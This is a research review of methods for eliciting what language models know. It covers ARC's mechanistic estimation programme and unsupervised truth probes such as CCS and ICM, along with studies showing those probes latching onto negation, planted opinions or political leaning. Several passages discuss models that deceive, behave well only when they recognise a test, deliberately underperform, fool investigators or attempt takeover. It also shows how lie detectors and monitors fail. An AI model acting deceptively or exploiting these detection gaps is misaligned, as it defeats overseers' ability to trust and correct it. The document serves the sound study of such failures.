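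*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) announces Christiano's return as executive director and defends the principle from experience. Suppose someone simulates billiard balls and expects them to spread evenly, but finds that they gather on one side of the table. In essentially every case like this, he writes, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment. The exception is machine learning. Anyone can give GPT-5.6 a set of random maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that number by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks neural networks differ from other systems only in being more complex.

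Christiano considers this belief very likely to be true. ARC also needs explanations to be not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, so that an automated search can find them about as easily as training finds the model. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%. The history of mathematics is only modest evidence for it, because mathematicians chose which phenomena to study and had as long as they needed.

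Matolcsi finds even the principle about mathematics dubious, though plausible. He adds that a formal language for all heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and that ARC had made this project a low priority. Researchers can study narrower versions of the principle. For example, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of wide networks as a test case because their outputs are nearly independent, so a striking pattern in them would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

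### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more measurable goal, which is to estimate a network's average output at least as well as someone who runs it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* first states the *matching sampling principle* in a simple form. Let *M* be a network with weights *θ*. An estimator *G* receives the weights, an explanation *π* about as long as the weights or shorter, and a tolerance *ε*. For every choice of *θ* there should be an explanation with which *G* meets three conditions:

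- It takes no longer than running the network about 1/*ε*² times.
- Its squared error is at most *ε*² × Var(*M*), where Var(*M*) is the variance of the network's outputs. This is the error one would expect from averaging 1/*ε*² random samples.
- It is *mechanistic*.

If *ε* is 0.01, for example, the estimator has to do as well as 10,000 random samples in about the same time.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, *c*, that acts as a randomly chosen question. The explanation has to be ready before anyone chooses the question, and the estimator has to match sampling on average over questions.

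ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must not extrapolate from inputs it has tried to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a simple argument from its weights gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has no structural reason to expect the same output from the other inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator may answer 1 only if it has such an explanation.

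A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, so this rule is more reasonable than it seems. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, extends the rule to every part of a model, so that a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples doesn't count as established either. He adds that studying neurons one at a time would miss deception, which depends on how they interact. He wants to break a model into simple pieces that cannot combine to produce deception.

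ARC thinks such an estimator could do as well as sampling because, in its view, a large gap between a predicted value and the true one must have a cause. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, while the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. This might be because parts of the circuit share inputs, which an explanation can include. Alternatively, only ten of the input bits may matter, and the circuit may happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains that number, but an estimator told which ten bits matter can try every combination.

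An estimator that only matched sampling would be of little use, since sampling already exists. ARC hopes that one able to match it on every network will do far better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. A variant of the principle requires that an algorithm running alongside training can find the explanation in about the time training takes, which resembles the 2021 limit on computation. Running during training would also let the algorithm track structure as it forms, which matters because cryptography can make a finished network unreadable.

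### Estimates for random networks

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In these simple networks, each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before and applies a fixed function to the total, by default ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over random inputs.

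The algorithm never runs an input through the network. Instead, it calculates how the distribution of signals changes from layer to layer:

1. It starts with the distribution of the inputs, which are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. It uses a layer's weights to calculate the means and covariances of the weighted totals.
3. It calculates how ReLU changes these quantities. If a total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*, for example, its average after ReLU is *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*.
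4. It repeats this for each layer and returns the means at the output.

Means and covariances describe a bell curve completely, but ReLU produces signals that don't follow one. So the algorithm can also track higher *cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. If it tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network with *n* neurons per layer, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ.

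| Method | Squared error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about *ε*² | about *n*²/*ε*² |
| Best version of the algorithm | about *ε*² | about *n*/*ε*² |

The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of *n*, ignoring constants. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, random weights, and an error small enough that *ε*² is at most about 1/*n*².

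Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. They also often take longer to run in practice, because ARC hasn't optimised the code for real hardware.

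The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues made the last function output 1 when its total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times smaller, around two in a million, the algorithm's typical error was still under 30% of the true value.

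Relative error is the right measure here because absolute error can make an uninformative estimate of a rare event look accurate. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock. Guessing that a random combination has no chance of opening the lock gives a tiny absolute error, but it takes no work and contains no information about the lock. An estimator could look extremely accurate on rare disasters just by predicting that they never happen.

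ARC had earlier studied rare outputs of language models. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling there too, but his team then moved to random networks to develop the theory. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the new result to the base case of a proof by induction. All networks start out random, so ARC hopes to find a way to update the estimator after each training step.

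That update would be the harder part. In a random network the low-order cumulants contain most of the relevant information, but training can make some higher-order ones important. ARC would like to give the estimator "advice" about which to track. For example, the advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doesn't think this quite works as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights, and the estimator would then need a compact description of the scrambled result instead of the weights.

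### An open contest

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on the algorithm. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

In the first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and variations on sampling tended to do best. A contestant's survey, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), describes one of the more successful mechanistic entries. At the last layer, that entry had 77% less error than the version of ARC's method that tracks third-order cumulants, but 7.94 times the error of a carefully structured form of sampling.

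According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers then made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that methods like ARC's could compete. In September, 504aldo, a contestant in about tenth place, reported in *Everything we tried* that his method scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on a measure that combines error and computation. Anthropic's Claude wrote the code under his direction. The method extends ARC's algorithm with constants fitted to eight sample networks, so its estimates for a network aren't deduced from that network's weights alone.

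The reversal between the two phases supports ARC's existing account of when its method works. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers. The ratio *L*/*n* was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second, which makes this bound 512 times smaller when *K* is 3. But the contest hasn't shown that mechanistic methods can match the best sampling in deep, narrow networks, which the matching sampling principle requires.

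### From an estimate to a safer model

In June 2026, Winer, who stresses that he speaks only for himself, described how ARC hopes to produce a safe model. While a developer trains the model, a tool would detect each new piece of structure and turn it into advice for the estimator. The estimator would combine this advice with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure. The developer would then train the model to lower that chance, perhaps without ever having seen the model fail. Most of the five ingredients Winer lists don't exist yet.

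| Ingredient | State of the work in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators for a wide range of computations | Good results for wide random networks and some other random problems; limited progress on trained ones |
| A way to detect structure during training and turn it into advice | Ideas, but no general method |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Not ARC's main focus until it can explain networks on purely computational tasks |
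| A mathematical definition of what to reward | May be slow and impractical to compute; ARC often assumes a reliable but slow detector of catastrophes |
| Anomaly detection | Now optional |

The "other random problems" include estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that these problems have no learned parameters, so their estimators need no explanation *π*. The problems therefore don't test the riskier of ARC's two bets, that it can find explanations.

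Small trained models do test this. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Replying to comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. The largest language models have at least a billion times as many parameters.

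### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

Matolcsi's greatest doubts are about facts that have no explanation inside the model. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the deeper causes lie in American history. Anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But if they may also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, their explanation can't be used to detect a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi knew of no principled way to distinguish these two kinds of brute fact.

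In 2026 someone who had returned to ARC replied that its plan had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent. It would accept facts without explanation only if they were about data from the outside world, and would look for the simplest set of such facts from which the model's behaviour follows. This search would favour simple facts like "Obama follows Barack", and shouldn't adopt "This model always behaves nicely" because that claim is about as complicated as the model.

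This makes the distinction much clearer, but nobody has tested whether it would hold in a real search. Matolcsi had already raised a related doubt, that a preference for simplicity helps training find a capable model but doesn't necessarily exclude a scheming one. ARC needs a search that reliably reveals the scheming.

Matolcsi also objected that an algorithm rewarded for good explanations might work on the wrong ones. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. Gravity would explain both facts, so the algorithm might rediscover Newton's laws instead of looking for deception. ARC would have to tell the algorithm what is worth explaining, and Matolcsi saw no plan for doing so.

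ARC now hopes to find a single explanation that captures everything a network has learned, so that it doesn't have to choose what to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would have about a trillion parameters. The estimator would work out the remaining unstructured details by itself, and would become more accurate with more computing time. ARC admits that this makes the plan look more ambitious. It still has to choose which facts about the outside world to model, and hopes that the facts needed to predict the network's training loss will include everything the network could have learned.

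A model's success can also depend on things outside it, such as a calculator, the internet or the people it talks to. Matolcsi couldn't see how an explanation limited to what the model knows could account for such success. The 2026 reply proposes using ordinary machine learning to learn facts such as "the calculator gives accurate results" and then treating them as given. The estimates would then depend on whether those learned facts remain true in new situations, which would bring back some of the uncertainty that ARC wants to avoid.

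Matolcsi reports that people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower. He still thought the work had a decent chance of producing some useful practical technique. In 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He considers it 20–30% likely that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he regards ARC's work as a backup in case they do. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

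### What would success guarantee?

If ARC's approach fully worked, a developer could get a good estimate of how often a model would cause a specified kind of harm on a specified range of inputs, even if the harm were far too rare to observe. The estimate would not prove that the harm cannot happen, and it would not give the developer an honest answer to whatever question they asked.

| | ARC's goal in 2021 | ARC's goal in 2026 |
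|---|---|---|
| Result | An answer in ordinary language | A number |
| Questions covered | Anything people understand and the model knows | Anything someone can define mathematically |
| Required reliability | No plausible counterexample for any model | At least as accurate as sampling, on average |
| How to check progress | Look for a story in which the method fails | Prove a theorem or measure the error |

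*Competing with sampling* requires its estimator to work for every choice of weights, but averages the error over random questions. Winer states a version that also averages over random networks of a given kind. Because both versions average the error, the estimate could be badly wrong about the one question a developer cares about. Training the model to lower the estimate makes this more dangerous, because training may find a model whose risk the estimator underestimates instead of a safe one. Winer therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate under such training, which the average-case principle doesn't guarantee.

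A developer can still learn a good deal from a number. In his replies to comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers a chess program that sometimes chooses not to play well. The estimator would never report that the program isn't trying, but it would lower its estimate of the program's chance of winning. Similarly, a developer could ask for the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and that probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over.

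This fails if the model can also fool the investigators. In the vault, the owner could ask for the chance that an inspector will find the diamond missing tomorrow. The answer would expose a faked camera picture, but not a replica that the inspector takes for the real diamond. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most revealing moment. He thinks the answer would provide most of what ARC wants, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof". He says ARC will eventually have to define questions about the causes of what people observe as well as about the observations, which brings it back to the problem it posed in 2021.

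## Can truth be found in a model without labels?

While ARC worked on theory, other researchers looked for knowledge in the activations of existing models. A probe that learns from human labels may copy human mistakes, as a human simulator does. But people can state some rules about truth without knowing any answers, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true. An *unsupervised* method uses no labels and searches the activations for something that follows such rules.

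### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known method of this kind is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They describe ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem, and their own problem as an empirical one on which current models allow progress. CCS works like this:

1. Turn each question into a *contrast pair*, two texts that differ only in the answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is *x*⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is *x*⁻.
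2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Otherwise the easiest difference for a probe to detect would be the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that converts each activation into a probability *p* that the text is true. The probe should minimise the average, over all pairs, of

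   [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

5. To answer a question, average *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), and say "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero.

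| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but can't tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues called whichever group gave the higher accuracy the true one. This uses a little information from the labels and means a CCS probe can't score below 50%. They also outlined a way to make this choice without labels, using statements joined by "and".

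*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested CCS on six language models and ten data sets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The tests used up to 1,000 examples from each data set and worded each question in about nine ways. Without labels, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' *zero-shot* answers, which they give when asked a question without being shown any examples. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much as zero-shot accuracy when the wording of the question changed. These averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets. A probe trained on the models' activations with correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations held information that CCS missed.

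Burns and colleagues also ran a test closer to the purpose of ELK. They put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that a model would imitate the errors while its activations still represented the truth. Most of the models were hardly affected, but the zero-shot accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model was 83.8%, compared with 82.1% before. UnifiedQA's activations may have represented correct answers that it didn't give, but a footnote in the paper reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. None of the tests involved a model that was actively lying, because Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable test at the time.

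### What else is consistent?

CCS depends on the claim that few features in a model are as consistent as truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of a question can achieve a loss as low as a probe for truth. Suppose a property *h* equals 1 or 0, and a probe gives *h* to the "Yes" text and 1 − *h* to the "No" text. The two numbers sum to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero.

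The property could be what a particular person believes. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond from the vault and faked the camera picture to fool the evaluator. A probe that tracks the truth gives 0 to "Yes, the diamond is there" and 1 to "No, it isn't". A probe that tracks the evaluator's belief gives them 1 and 0 instead, and both probes have a loss of zero.

The theorem shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe may not be able to represent all of them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that training tends to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, and that nobody has a good theoretical reason to expect that feature to be truth.

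Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that adding more rules of logic helps only a little. A probe could give a sentence the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, and give its negation the remaining probability, so that the two always sum to one. Requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some alternatives to truth but leave many others. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise concludes that coherence isn't enough. It proposes that a representation of belief should also be accurate, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does.

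#### Experiments with negation

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50–57%, hardly better than chance.

Most of the probes had learned to detect negation. A probe on the model's last layer gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each were true. The normalisation step should have removed this difference but didn't. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better normalisation might work, but this wouldn't affect their argument about coherence.

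The probes they trained with labels also failed on negated sentences. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences about other subjects were right about 81–83% of scientific facts, but only 37–41% of negated ones. Adding the affirmative scientific facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

#### Experiments with distractions

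Farquhar and colleagues planted distractions in the text to see whether a probe would find them instead of the right answer. They compared CCS with two standard methods that don't use consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and *k*-means, which sorts the activations into clusters. The main results come from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

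In one experiment, the task was to decide whether a film review was positive, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS, PCA and *k*-means all fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. PCA and *k*-means usually sorted the prompts by the random word. So did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, and some of them did so perfectly.

Random words are unlikely to appear as a distraction in real data, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's view rather than the review's actual sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a smaller model with a different design and extra training in following instructions, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt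 repeated her opinion several times.

Finally, Farquhar and colleagues used a prompt that didn't state Alice's opinion. Its examples showed her naming the topic of each text correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always labelled wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while PCA and *k*-means mostly gave the correct one.

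A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still available in the activations, but the unsupervised methods had found something else. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. When her opinion was in the prompt, a probe could have succeeded just by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one at the end. The experiment with companies is harder to explain this way, because her answer wasn't in the prompt.

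These experiments also suggest that consistency contributes little to the success of CCS. CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Burns and colleagues had already found that classifying the pairs by the main direction in which their activations differed, with no consistency loss, was nearly as accurate as CCS (70.1% compared with 71.2%). The contrast pairs themselves may account for much of this accuracy, because the two texts in a pair are almost identical except that one is true.

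### Making a whole set of labels coherent

CCS checks each statement against its own negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), which looks for labels that make sense together across a whole data set. ICM uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. It works on *pretrained* models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to act as assistants.

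ICM gives a set of labels *D* the score

*U*(*D*) = *α* × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*P* is *mutual predictability*. For each labelled example, ICM shows the model all the others and finds the probability the model gives to that example's label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to a maths problem that are both labelled "true". *α*, usually 50 at first, sets the balance between *P* and *I*.

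Suppose a model is given four labelled comparisons of how harmless two actions are (the probabilities here are invented). If honesty is labelled more harmless than lying, and writing correct code more harmless than cheating on its tests, the labels fit a single idea of harmlessness. The model might then give each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three, so *P* is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4. If honesty is still labelled more harmless than lying, but cheating is labelled more harmless than writing correct code, the model might give each label a probability of only 0.5, and *P* falls to about −2.8.

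Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example, usually an unlabelled one, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the current set.
3. If this creates a contradiction, change the labels involved to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the changes if the score rises. If it falls by an amount *d*, keep them with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* decreases over time.
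5. Repeat from step 2, revisiting some earlier labels.

Occasionally accepting a worse score keeps the search from getting stuck. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start, when *T* is 10, but only about a 1% chance after 2,500 steps. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues used the labels to train or prompt Llama 3 models on four tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

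| Task | Accuracy with the benchmark's correct labels | Accuracy with ordinary human labels | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy of a CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 78.1% | | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Misconceptions | 92.0% | | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | | 79.7% | |

The last task is the most relevant to ELK, because the model is much better at it than people. Five annotators were correct about 60% of the time on the test set, so a model that imitated them would have done far worse than ICM.

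Anthropic researchers, who did most of this work, also used a faster version of ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a *reward model* on those labels to score the assistant's replies during training. The assistant did about as well on average as one whose reward model was trained on high-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and code. When Wen and colleagues tested the reward models themselves, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average.

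#### How much of this is due to coherence?

ICM's results seemed almost too good to its inventors, so they repeated the experiments to make sure they hadn't accidentally trained on the correct labels. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined the method's components and found simpler explanations for some of its success.

They first showed the model a few examples with random labels. This alone recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of prompts with many correct labels, depending on the task. The examples probably help by clarifying the task and the answer format. They then fed the model's predictions back in as examples for the next round (*bootstrapping*) and removed contradictions between rounds. This recovered 83–100% of the gap without ICM's computationally intensive search for mutual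 predictability.

Part of the table's original 90.9% on the misconceptions task also came from leaked information. The consistency rule revealed which answers to a question had the same correct label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and its wrong answers include Rome and Moscow. If the model confidently classifies one of them as wrong, the rule marks the others wrong as well.

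Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code. On the helpfulness task, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had finished 256 examples, and someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

Correct labels regained their advantage when the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Models trained on correct labels improved by roughly 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly stayed the same or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM itself at this size. They suggest that large training runs teach a model something new, which a method that only draws out existing knowledge can't do.

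### When truth doesn't stand out

Wen and colleagues built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They always counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of two, but they did not give ICM this rule. ICM did no better than chance, because the rule is unrelated to what the model has learned about good poetry. Wen and colleagues concluded that ICM can elicit only concepts that are *salient*, meaning that they stand out to the model.

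A missing concept is less dangerous than a false one that stands out more than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests this condition and two others that ordinary benchmarks lack. It compares CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It doesn't test ICM, but bootstrapping had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

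#### Distracting features

Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points when they added odd punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense. This fits the idea that unsupervised methods follow whatever stands out most, since an expert's opinion stands out more than grammar does.

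Political statements from a fact-checking website had two independent labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exception was a method that combined the votes of many PCA directions. That method didn't help with online comments, where most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

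An earlier paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately to remove distractions. Canavan and colleagues tested this on the problems that included the professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA.

#### Rare failures and unanswerable questions

Safety work often involves looking for a few bad cases among many good ones. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on an easier labelled task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 on the larger model. On maths, CCS and PCA did much worse than usual when trained on only correct solutions, but as well as usual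 or better when trained on only incorrect ones, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

A good method should also be less confident when a question has no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on the right to bear arms. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them were about as confident about the political opinions. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same team, bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Purely unsupervised probes sometimes learned to tell maths from politics, a distinction that is consistent across the data set but has nothing to do with truth.

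Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because they had the correct answers. A developer would use an unsupervised method when nobody has those answers, so the method could fail without anyone noticing.

### Consistent but dishonest

ARC had worried in 2021 that a reporter could give human answers and adjust them until they passed every consistency check. In the experiments, probes passed the CCS check without any such adjustment, because negation, random words and opinions already satisfied it. Consistency under negation therefore doesn't identify truth, either in theory or in the experiments.

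However, ARC's proposed check was much harder to pass because it compared answers across many inputs. ARC also meant to use it together with labels for easy questions, which would eliminate a probe that looks for "Banana". Canavan and colleagues tested a rough equivalent, with the same form as ARC's loss with a penalty, by training a probe on labelled easy examples while penalising its CCS loss on unlabelled hard ones. This sometimes did better than either part alone, but it didn't reliably solve any of the three problems. The result is evidence against simple consistency penalties, but it doesn't show whether stricter ones would work.

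Better consistency rules might still pick out the wrong beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues predicted that future methods would confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of people it can simulate, since those beliefs are consistent too. Representing what different political groups or cultures think would help a model predict internet text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from 8,916 responses by three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight lie-detection probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when they had to tell a character's false answers from its true ones.

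Coherent falsehoods can also be as easy to learn as the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes very small models trained on equal amounts of correct and incorrect mathematics. When all the errors followed one false rule, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability than a false one 47% of the time. When the errors came from ten different rules, this rose to 90%. But the correct answer's share of the total probability fell from 48% to 39%, so the models hadn't become more truthful overall. The correct answer won more of the individual comparisons because the false answers split the remaining probability among themselves.

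ICM selects labels that are jointly likely under the pretrained model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical defence of this approach. It treats the pretrained model as the best available starting assumption about the world, so the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description given what the model has learned. But a widespread misconception might also have a short description if it appears consistently throughout the training text.

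ARC's more specific fear, that a method would report human beliefs on questions where people are wrong, is still largely untested. The closest test used a professor's opinion, but that was a random hint in the prompt, not a mistake people would really make. There is some evidence against the fear, since ICM did much better than the annotators at guessing an author's gender. However, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model was already right about 75% of the time when they just asked it, so there was little hidden knowledge left to elicit.

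## Do probes trained on easy cases work on hard ones?

The first strategy that ARC rejected in 2021 was to train on questions people can answer and hope for correct answers on the rest. ARC's counterexample shows only that this strategy could fail. Experimenters can train probes this way and measure how often they fail on existing models. They call it *easy-to-hard generalisation* when a probe trained only on cases people can label also gives correct answers on cases they can't.

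Testing whether probes trained on easy cases work on hard ones requires a model that internally represents the correct answer but outputs a different one. It also requires hard questions whose answers the experimenters know but leave out of the probe's training data.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contains "Bob". They built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, and gave each question both a correct label and a label that follows a false rule. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 25 + 31 = 66 true and 25 + 31 = 56 false. In a dataset about capitals, he assumes the largest city in a region is its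 capital.

Mallen and colleagues did this with eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each dataset, which produced 96 "quirky" models. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For example, harder sums have larger numbers, and harder questions about cities involve smaller places.

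In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either. In Bob's prompts, the probe will repeat his mistakes if it learned to track the model's answer, but not if it learned to track the correct one.

| Probe, tested on hard questions | AUROC against the truth |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's answers, tested on Bob's prompts | 0.53 |
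| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's prompts | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct answers, tested on Alice's prompts | 0.87 |

The best probe therefore recovered (0.79 − 0.53)/(0.87 − 0.53) of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers, or 75% when calculated from unrounded figures. When both training and test questions covered every level of difficulty and only the name changed, the best probe recovered 89%. The best probe was ordinary logistic regression on contrast pairs. CCS, which looks for consistency under negation, recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, although it was designed for unlabelled data of this kind.

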